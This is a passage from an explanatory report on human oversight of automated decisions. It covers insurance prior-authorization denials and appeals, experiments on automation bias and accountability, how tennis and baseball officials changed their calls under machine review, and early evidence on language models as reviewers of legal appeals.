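Waiting alone could explain much of it. In a hospital association survey cited by Senator Cantwell's office, procedures in Washington that used to get approval within about two weeks were taking four to eight. An extra wait of two to six weeks pushes that many weeks' worth of procedures out of a 26-week period, or roughly 8–23% of them. Delays differed in other states, so this range is only a rough guide to the possible effect. Figures for July to December would help distinguish late treatment from treatment that doctors had abandoned,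 because only the late treatment should show up in them.

The vendors Humata and Cohere did not give Think Global Health data on denials, and both told it to ask CMS. CMS still plans to add services to the pilot, according to TechTarget, and a Senate attempt to end the pilot failed over the summer.

### Do appeals repair the mistakes?

Appeals correct some wrong denials, but patients and doctors file too few to make up for a poor first review. KFF counted 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials for 2024. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of them, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of those at least in part. The reversals were 80.7% of the appeals but only 9.3% of the denials.

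When few people appeal, an insurer can expect most of its denials to stand even if it loses most appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, its nerve-test policy would have produced about 890 appeals a year, and Cigna would have kept about 95% of the savings even if it had lost every appeal.

A successful appeal also comes late. Van Terheyden already had his blood test and was arguing about a bill, but a patient waiting for authorization may go without treatment. One Washington patient in the pilot said it took more than two months to overturn a mistaken denial, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

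### Four in five of whom?

A reversal rate of about 80% on prior authorizations does not establish that about 80% of all denials are wrong. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a senior member of Congress, drew a more cautious conclusion in a letter to Cigna. According to ProPublica, she wrote that if the rate was "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was probably making patients pay for care that their insurance should have covered.

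The trouble is that nobody knows what would have happened to the 88.5% of denials without an appeal. If u is the share of those that an appeal would have reversed, the reversible share of all denials is

0.093 + 0.885u.

The share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the unappealed denials would have been reversed, to 97.8%, if all of them would have been. The popular figure of about 80% assumes that unappealed denials would have been reversed just as often as appealed ones.

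It also matters who appeals. If we assume for simplicity that every appeal is decided correctly, each row in this table produces exactly the published figures, with 11.5% of denials appealed and 80.7% of appeals successful.

| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrong denials appealed | Right denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% |
| 81% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

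The top row is hard to believe because it requires almost everyone with a good case to appeal. The bottom row is also doubtful because it requires people with hopeless cases to appeal as often as people with strong ones. A doctor's office that knows it forgot to attach a scan, for example, has an obvious reason to appeal. The rows in between are all plausible, but they imply very different amounts of error.

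Appeals don't always reach the right answer, either. An insurer can wrongly uphold a denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's first appeal. A reversal based on new paperwork doesn't mean the first reviewer misjudged the file she had, and some reversals are only partial.

A rise in appeals would provide some evidence about whether the denials people accept are similar to the ones they appeal. KFF describes new AI tools that draft appeal letters for patients and doctors. If such tools doubled the number of appeals and insurers still reversed about 80%, the two groups of denials would look similar. If most of the extra appeals failed, that would suggest people with strong cases had already been appealing. The test would be imperfect, because better letters might also win weaker cases.

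A random sample would be more direct. An insurer or regulator could randomly pick 400 denials that nobody had appealed, add any missing documents, and give the complete files to clinicians who don't know the original decision and have no financial stake in the result. If these clinicians would have approved a quarter of them, the share among all unappealed denials would probably be between about 21% and 29%. The reviewers should also record which denials could be seen to be wrong from the original file alone, since the first clinician could have caught those before signing.

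## What makes a reviewer notice that the system is wrong?

Records of real decisions rarely show which of a system's outputs were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant mistakes and see how many a reviewer corrects. Participants also have little reason to fear a later audit, so if they leave a mistake uncorrected, they probably overlooked it or believed the output was right.

### A mark of five out of ten

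In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to mark one piece of student work each. Every teacher also saw an incorrect earlier mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers marked work that deserved an 8, with four of five answers right, and the rest marked work that deserved a 2, with only one right. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grader.

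The mistake wasn't hard to find, because the teachers had a list of the right answers. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points away from the fair mark. The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Mistake in the earlier mark | Colleague label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 3 points too generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

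On average, the teachers left roughly half of the harsh mistake uncorrected, and more than half of the generous one. The average of 1.38 could mean that nearly half of the teachers kept the 5 and the others corrected it fully, or that most teachers corrected it only partly.

The AI label had a clear effect only on the harsh mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers left 0.30 points more error there, or 22% more, with the AI label than with the colleague label, after adjusting for subject, region and the teachers' characteristics. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label had no detectable effect on the generous mark, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on the harsh mark. A test on both groups together does suggest that the label's effect depended on the direction of the mistake.

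An unduly harsh mark is loosely comparable to a wrong denial, so the result is a bad sign for offices that rely on people to catch wrong denials. But every teacher saw an earlier mark, so the experiment can't show how much the 5 influenced them. Some may just have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. And since every earlier mark was wrong, a teacher who distrusted them all would have looked like an excellent reviewer.

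The label's effect is better supported than the paper's explanation for it. The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers thinking the harsh AI grader was competent, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

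Being confident with technology didn't seem to help. The label's effect on the harsh mark was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but from these results an office has no reason to expect its most technically confident staff to be its best reviewers.

### Contrary evidence in plain sight

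*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two ways people accept a machine's mistakes. In weak automation bias, they don't look at easily available evidence against the machine's output. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clerk who never opens an applicant's payslip needs a reason or a reminder to open it, but neither will help a clerk who has read the payslip and still believes the software.

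An older experiment shows that people can often go wrong even when they know which source to trust. Skitka's *Automation* describes 80 students who worked on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

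The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so too much faith in its reliability doesn't explain their mistakes. They were also steering with a joystick throughout, so some may never have checked the instruments. Despite these mistakes, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84. Office software could likewise reduce the total number of mistakes but make staff worse at catching the ones that remain.

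Experience partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they rated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

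*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that other radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but extra information that the AI lacked did.

The two results are compatible. A radiologist who moved halfway towards every suggestion would follow the bad ones too far and the good ones not far enough. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one problem and worsen the other, because she has no way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

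Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they could see for themselves. This is a mistake if both come from the same image. Similarly, if software denies a request because of a blurred payslip, and the reviewer agrees after reading the same payslip, the office still has only one piece of evidence against the applicant.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

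Reviewers may also check advice less carefully when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. Their participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

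People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which the paper treats as a lack of evidence for automation bias. The comparison can't show whether they relied too much on both. In a second study of 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

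The pattern didn't appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, so the earlier result isn't proof that officials behave the same way. The researchers ran the repeat shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time, or they may differ from other people in some more lasting way, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

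### When the reviewer already knows about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre went further and told people that their software might discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 decisions, choosing which of two applicants to hire or lend to.

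The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Professionals earned more if they picked someone who had scored well or repaid a lot. Some professionals had no software, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

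Despite the warning, professionals using the generic AI were no less likely to follow it than others were to follow the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI eliminated that preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI, according to the Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025). This is accurate but could be misread, because they did not follow the advice closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The advice still influenced choices enough to change which groups did well.

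It's also debatable whether the generic AI's advice was wrong. The advice was bad by the standard of equal treatment, but the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair AI, at about 91% compared with 85% (though the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of applicants). Most participants would also have earned more by always following whichever AI they had.

In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. So even a reviewer who knows that a system discriminates might not override it unless her employer makes clear that she should.

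### Permission to adjust

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people use an algorithm more if they can change its answer. In an online prediction task, 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the final decisions were less accurate than they would have been without the option. One possible reason is that some questions were hard for both the algorithm and the participants, who would have had no better answer of their own.

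The algorithm and the human adviser were equally accurate, so participants gained no accuracy by choosing the algorithm more often. An office whose software is more accurate than its staff would benefit from using it more. Suppose the software errs in 10% of cases and unaided staff in 20%, and staff use the software for 60% of cases. The overall error rate is 14%. If letting staff adjust the software's output raises use to 67%, the overall error rate falls only if the error rate in those cases, after adjustments, is below about 11%.

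Summarizing their study, Sele and Chugunova say this trade-off probably depends on how reliable the software is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can examine the information behind the recommendation. The last seems especially important, because hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up the records that the tool had misread.

It also matters when the reviewer sees the system's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, which they received either before or after forming their own view. Incorrect help affected their judgments, particularly when it came first. A reviewer who has already written down an answer can compare it with the system's.

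A general warning seems to do less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read a warning that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't read the warning. But the difference between the two groups' estimates of how often it was wrong, 24% and 21%, wasn't statistically significant. It is also easier to notice that a system makes mistakes than to identify which outputs are wrong.

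### Does accountability cure automation bias?

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's actions, seems to have discouraged counsellors in Poland's job centres from overriding the software. But some laboratory studies suggest that it makes people more careful with automation, so its effect probably depends on what people have to justify.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish being held accountable for how one makes a decision from being held accountable for its result. A caseworker who is accountable for her procedure might have to show that she compared the software's income figure with the payslip. If she is accountable for the result, she has to show that the decision was right.

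In the best-known experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, counts this among the studies in which accountability improved performance, but says it's unclear whether the older findings apply to today's automation.

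Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable during simulated flights, which had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. That doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The same doubt applies to *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which also compares people by whether they felt accountable.

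Another experiment gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students made more errors when the aid was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but only if they were not held accountable. This is encouraging, but each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students.

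More recent evidence is limited. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied accountability in 40 people working alongside an AI, but they mainly examined how participants shared resources, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to have focused more on labels and warnings. A repeat of the 2000 experiment with a current AI system and professional reviewers would be valuable.

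The evidence that accountability reduces errors is mostly about holding people accountable for performance or accuracy. This may not work as well in an office as in a laboratory, where the researchers know every right answer and can hold people to it. Suppose an inspector checks one in 50 of the software's denials, and a clerk signs them all without reading the files. If the inspector looks only at results and a quarter of the denials are wrong, he will catch the clerk on one denial in 200. If only 1% are wrong, he will catch her on one in 5,000. An inspector who asks to see how she checked each file would catch her on one in 50, however accurate the software is.

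Reviewers who are held accountable for following a procedure can still complete its steps without considering the evidence. A log can show that a clerk opened a payslip, but not whether she read it.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The Greek teachers marked one piece of work and the European professionals made 12 choices, while a caseworker may use the same system every day for years. A researcher reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Tech Policy Press) that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and that this made it harder for them to spot even obvious errors later. If that holds for caseworkers, short experiments will tend to overstate how vigilant reviewers are after a year in the job.

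Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that an experiment's design can also change how much people follow the system. They discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. In one of their models, a judge ignores the score until she has seen it in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows her the score in half her cases will find no effect, even though she would follow every recommendation if the court used the score in every case. The model assumes that judges behave this way. The trial didn't measure whether they do, and its design couldn't rule it out.

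Career consequences are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that recruited online workers to make decisions with AI. Roughly 40 mention a flat payment and no bonus for good decisions. One paid each participant $2.50. A participant who earns the same amount whatever she decides has little reason to check carefully, but she also has no manager to fear. A caseworker has more reason to check and more reason to keep quiet about what she finds, so laboratory results could overestimate or underestimate how often caseworkers defer.

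Most of these experiments also contain far more mistakes than reviewers would see in a well-run office. All the Greek teachers saw a wrong mark, and the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. A caseworker who reads 40 files a day with software that gets one file in 200 wrong will see one mistake a week on average. In another of Raji and Liu's models, people follow a system less as they see it make more mistakes. If that model is right, experiments with so many mistakes make reviewers more sceptical than they would be at work.

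The flight simulator came closer to realistic conditions, since the aid failed to announce only 6 of 100 events. Students who relied on it still missed about 40% of those six events. An event occurred about every 40 seconds, and a gauge that left its normal range returned to it after ten seconds if nobody responded. A clerk can spend longer on a file, but she may have to stay alert for a week to catch one mistake.

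## How do people decide when they know a machine will check them?

In some arrangements, a caseworker decides first, without seeing the software's answer, and the software then checks her decision and may correct it. She can't defer to an answer she hasn't seen, but knowing that the software may correct her could affect what she decides.

The best measurements of this effect come from professional sport. Officials make thousands of similar decisions, cameras show which ones were correct, and a machine can overrule an official in front of a crowd.

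### How a tennis challenge works

In the mid-2000s, a top tennis match usually had nine line umpires, who called balls in or out, and a chair umpire who could overrule them. In March 2006, the men's professional tour began to let players challenge a call. The stadium screen then showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, and the result was final. Players had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded.

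Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 589 men's tennis matches with Hawk-Eye review and 109 without it. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed whether or not anyone challenged, and at seven tournaments it did so before players could challenge calls. The study therefore avoids the selective labels problem that complicates research on bail. Hawk-Eye's average error is about 3.6 mm, small next to a ball 67 mm wide, so the researchers treat its readings as the truth. Officials also have no private information that could make "in" the right call for a ball that landed out.

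The Hawk-Eye records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, an official must have called it in. Records of successful challenges showed which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed.

Wrongly calling a ball out causes more trouble than wrongly calling it in. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye reverses the call, the challenger wins the point and play moves on. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so after it is reversed, the chair umpire has to award the point or replay it, depending on whether the other player could have returned the ball. The players may dispute that decision too.

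### More wrong "in" calls, fewer wrong "out" calls

With review in place, officials called more of the closest balls in. Without review, they wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that share was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the share of balls up to 20 mm inside the line that they wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower.

The first of these changes just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the second could easily be chance (p = 0.256). The evidence is stronger across several distances. Wrong "out" calls also fell by 7.7 points among balls 20–40 mm inside the line. The rise just outside the line exceeds the average change over the first 40 mm inside it by a statistically significant 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

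Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes doesn't seem to have made tennis officials less careful. Within 100 mm of the line, their overall mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, which is within the margin of error. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a baseball study, cites an earlier version of the tennis research as finding that review reduced overall errors on close calls, but the November 2026 version of that research reports only that accuracy did not measurably worsen.

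That average combines different results. On serves within 20 mm of the line, officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. On all other shots within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 points, though this result is borderline. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so officials who wanted to be more careful had more chance to do so on the slower shots. On a fast serve at the line, extra care may achieve little, and an official who fears a reversal can only change which way she guesses.

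### Avoiding trouble, or learning?

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid the messier kind of reversal. Another possibility is that they learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out, which would have produced much the same change. For every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls without review, compared with 6.3 and 6.2 with review.

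Officials' behavior after a reversal might help separate the two explanations. Later in the same match, they leaned away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. In one version of the analysis, they reacted more strongly to a reversed "out" call than to a reversed "in" call, by 8.9 points per reversal (p = 0.032), which fits the idea that they particularly disliked having "out" calls reversed. But when the researchers allowed the first, second and later reversals to have different effects, the difference was no longer statistically significant overall (p = 0.254), so we can't tell from these data how much of the shift was avoidance.

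It is also not certain that review caused the shift, because the tournaments that got it weren't chosen at random. Nearly all the tournaments without review came before those with it, so other changes during those years could have affected the calls. The researchers also couldn't identify individual officials, so they couldn't compare the same person's calls with and without review.

A leading tennis official told the researchers that training, instructions and the pool of umpires had stayed much the same. The share of the closest balls called in had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review and rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards, so an existing trend towards "in" calls doesn't explain the result either. But when the researchers compared only events observed both with and without review, the difference shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically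 significant (p = 0.152). The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### When is a check worth its price?

An organisation considering a checking system might estimate how many of its staff's past mistakes the system would have corrected, then compare that benefit with the price. Almog and colleagues point out that this assumes staff will keep making the same mistakes.

For each kind of mistake, let w be the harm done if it stands, r the cost of putting it right, and c the fraction of such mistakes that the review process corrects. With review, each initial mistake then costs on average

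(1 − c)w + cr.

If E₀ is the share of calls that are wrong without review and E₁ the share that are wrong at first with review, the saving per call is

E₀w − E₁[(1 − c)w + cr],

added up over both kinds of mistake. Review is worth having if the total is more than its price per call. The simpler calculation uses E₀ in both places.

In the tennis data, review corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Players did not challenge the rest. The table gives mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line.

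| | No review | Review, if officials had not changed | Review, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls made | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrong "out" calls made | 8.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes left after any corrections | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and correcting them costs nothing, review removes 4.9 mistakes per 100 calls, compared with the 3.7 that the simpler calculation predicts, so it would justify about 32% more spending.

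Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week at the time, or $80 per call if there were 625 close calls in that week, as Almog and colleagues assume. At that price, review would be worth buying if each mistake did at least $1,645 of harm, or $2,174 by the simpler calculation.

The result reverses if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, because officials made more wrong "in" calls. For example, if a wrong "in" call does $4,000 of harm and a wrong "out" call does $400, the tournament should buy the system according to the simpler calculation but not according to the fuller one.

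Review can also be worthwhile when correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it, because officials make fewer mistakes in the first place. If that is the only benefit, each mistake would have to do about $5,650 of harm to justify review at the Hawk-Eye price.

These sums use the raw figures, in which total initial mistakes fall by 1.4 per 100 calls. After adjusting for differences between the matches, the researchers can't rule out that mistakes didn't fall at all. The dollar figures are therefore best read as an illustration of how much staff behaviour can matter, and the 32% in particular could be too high.

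### Baseball's shrinking strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an area above home plate called the strike zone, and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call immediately, and cameras settle it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

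The league could have let the machine make every call. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that the league spent seven years refining the system, and that players, managers and fans strongly preferred a challenge system over full automation in a 2024 survey. Among fans, 47% wanted challenges, 30% wanted human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation.

Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the cameras overturned 54% of challenged calls in the first season. As with insurance appeals, that isn't the error rate for all calls, because players challenged only about four a game. Lee and colleagues found that players also left many wrong calls unchallenged.

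Lee and colleagues used 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 to study how umpires themselves changed. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated the point at which an umpire was equally likely to call a ball or a strike, and how sharply the calls changed around that point. In 2026, the umpires' zone shrank by more than the earlier trend predicted, especially at the bottom and on the side away from the batter. The sharpness of its edges stayed on trend, which means umpires moved the edges of the zone they were applying but didn't get better than the trend predicted at telling which side of an edge a pitch was on.

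As in tennis, the mix of mistakes changed. When the most common type of fastball passed just outside the zone, umpires wrongly called it a strike 25.0% of the time in 2026, compared with an average of 41.9% over the previous 11 seasons. When it passed just inside, they wrongly called it a ball 15.4% of the time, almost the same as before. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrong strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but wrong balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

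The challenges may not have caused this, because the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone at the same time. Umpires had also begun to call fewer borderline strikes in 2025, before any challenges, according to the fan site FanSided. They may have been preparing for the new system, or something else may have changed. Lee and colleagues compare 2026 with a straight line through the 11 earlier seasons. One unusual year would hardly move that line, so part of the change they measured in 2026 could have started in 2025.

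Comparisons within a single game avoid both problems because the definition of the zone doesn't change between innings. The tennis paper cites one such study, *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026) by Michopoulos and colleagues, as showing that umpires can shift their threshold during a game when the pressure from challenges is stronger on one side.

Lee and colleagues also looked at what umpires did after the cameras overturned a call. When a ball became a strike, umpires called more strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. When a strike became a ball, they seemed to call fewer there, though this result isn't statistically significant. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game. Umpires' clearest reaction to being overturned was to call more strikes, yet they called fewer over the season. The smaller zone is therefore unlikely to be just the sum of their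 reactions to individual overturned calls. A general awareness of the cameras or the new definition of the zone seems a better explanation.

Checks may also have reduced favouritism. Batters with several All-Star selections used to get a smaller, more favourable strike zone than other batters, and Lee and colleagues found that this advantage narrowed in 2026. *Umpires likely to favor pitchers of the same race or ethnicity* (University of Texas at Austin, 2007) reports that umpires were more likely to call strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but that this bias was weaker in ballparks that monitored calls electronically. The bias was also weaker at well-attended games, so human scrutiny seems to have had a similar effect.

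### Is it different when the checker is a machine?

Neither sport can show whether officials respond differently to a machine than to a person, because the machines introduced a kind of review that hadn't existed before. Cricket does offer some evidence that a person's presence matters. Fernando and George (2022), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found that umpires from the home country were less biased when they worked beside a neutral colleague, but not when monitors they couldn't see evaluated them.

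Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) make a more direct comparison in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photos and truthfully told each person whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their captions. Captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each one in the top 30% earned a $1 bonus. People competed only with others who had the same kind of grader, so believing that one kind was more lenient gave them no reason to work differently.

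People with the AI grader wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for those with the human grader. Among captions of the same length, the AI group's were worse by 12–21% of a standard deviation. This was true whether people or AI models did the scoring, so the writers hadn't just tailored their captions to ChatGPT. But because the AI group wrote longer captions, the same-length comparison doesn't show that their captions were worse overall.

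They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly from pasted text. Tool use doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better.

An office might accept somewhat worse work to make checking cheaper. Grading all the captions with AI cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the human graders cost $6,480 and needed an average of 54 hours each. If software graded caseworkers' written reasons for refusal and they responded as the caption writers did, they might write longer reasons with less thought behind them.

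*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* tested honesty instead of effort. Participants privately saw the result of a random draw, such as a die roll, and reported it. Higher numbers earned more money, but either a person or a machine might check the report, and participants could face a large penalty for a false one. When they knew exactly how the check worked, they cheated about as much with a machine as with a person. When the process was unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and fewer exaggerated only a little. They tended either to tell the truth or to claim the highest number.

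Cheating for money is quite different from making a doubtful decision on a request. The experiment is more relevant to staff who control what goes into the file, such as the Polish counsellors who could choose which answers to record. It suggests that an office should explain to staff how its software checks their work, but a full explanation would also reveal which mistakes the software can't detect.

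### From line calls to approvals and denials

Staff who expect a machine to check them may gradually shift towards whichever kind of mistake is less likely to be discovered. This is an inference from other settings, because no study of caseworkers measured how the mix of their mistakes changed when software began to check them.

The tennis evidence supports this only with a qualification. Officials made more wrong "in" calls, although Hawk-Eye corrected those more often than wrong "out" calls (33.8% against 21.6%). If officials were trying to avoid the unpleasantness of being overturned, an overturned "out" call must have felt more than one and a half times as bad as an overturned "in" call. The chance of exposure and its unpleasantness both matter, and they can favor different calls.

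Machine checks could push staff in a benefits office towards denying requests. Suppose the software compares approvals with tax records and exposes 40% of the wrong ones, while appeals expose only 10% of wrong denials. Denying a doubtful request then becomes the safer choice for staff, as it does when people audit approvals. Reversing a wrong approval may also mean recovering money that the claimant has already spent, which is likely to cause more argument than paying a claimant late.

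Caseworkers might respond less to machine checks than umpires do. They have more time to be careful, and in tennis, accuracy seemed to improve on the slower shots. Hawk-Eye is also almost always right, while a caseworker can often argue that the office's software has misread the file. Finally, most corrections in an office are private, though a supervisor may see them.

Even a modest response to being checked could cancel the benefit of the check. Suppose the staff of the invented office make all 10,000 decisions themselves, with 400 wrong approvals and 500 wrong denials. Appeals correct 50 of the wrong denials, leaving 850 mistakes. The office then buys the software that catches 40% of wrong approvals, and expects 690 mistakes to remain.

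But staff become more cautious and refuse another 450 requests, two-thirds of them valid. They now make 250 wrong approvals and 800 wrong denials. The software catches 100 of the wrong approvals and appeals correct 80 of the denials, so 870 mistakes remain, slightly more than before the office bought the software. Managers might still think the software was working well, because the number of wrong approvals getting through has fallen from 400 to 150 and nobody is counting the wrong denials.

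## Do automated reviewers correct more errors and defer less than people?

Hawk-Eye could safely overrule tennis officials because it was almost always right. The automated reviewer in a benefits office is more likely to be a large language model, which can misread a rule or a file just as a clerk can. When a case depends on a clear rule, the best models have applied it more reliably than federal judges. But models lean towards a verdict already in the file, and different models tend to make the same mistakes. A model that reviews another model's denials may therefore catch far fewer errors than its general accuracy suggests.

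A proper comparison would give people and models the same batch of real denials, establish the right answers separately, and count how many wrong and right denials each reviewer reverses. Experiments with judges partly do this by giving the same simulated case to people and to a model.

### One appeal for judges, students and GPT-4o

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The judges had to say whether the lower court's decision should stand, much as a reviewer must for a denial.

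The researchers varied whether the precedent, an earlier ruling, supported the lower court's decision or went against it. They also varied whether the case papers portrayed the defendant as sympathetic or unsympathetic, in ways that made no legal difference. This made four versions of the case, and only about eight of the 31 judges saw each one.

Precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had expected precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest effect of precedent, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) also found no such effect among 299 judges from seven countries.

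In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools and found the opposite result. The students' decisions depended on the law and not on sympathy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then put the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It behaved like the students, with precedent strongly affecting its decisions and sympathy leaving them unchanged. The researchers tried to make it decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. (Another language model, Claude, drafted that summary, and the researchers lightly edited it.)

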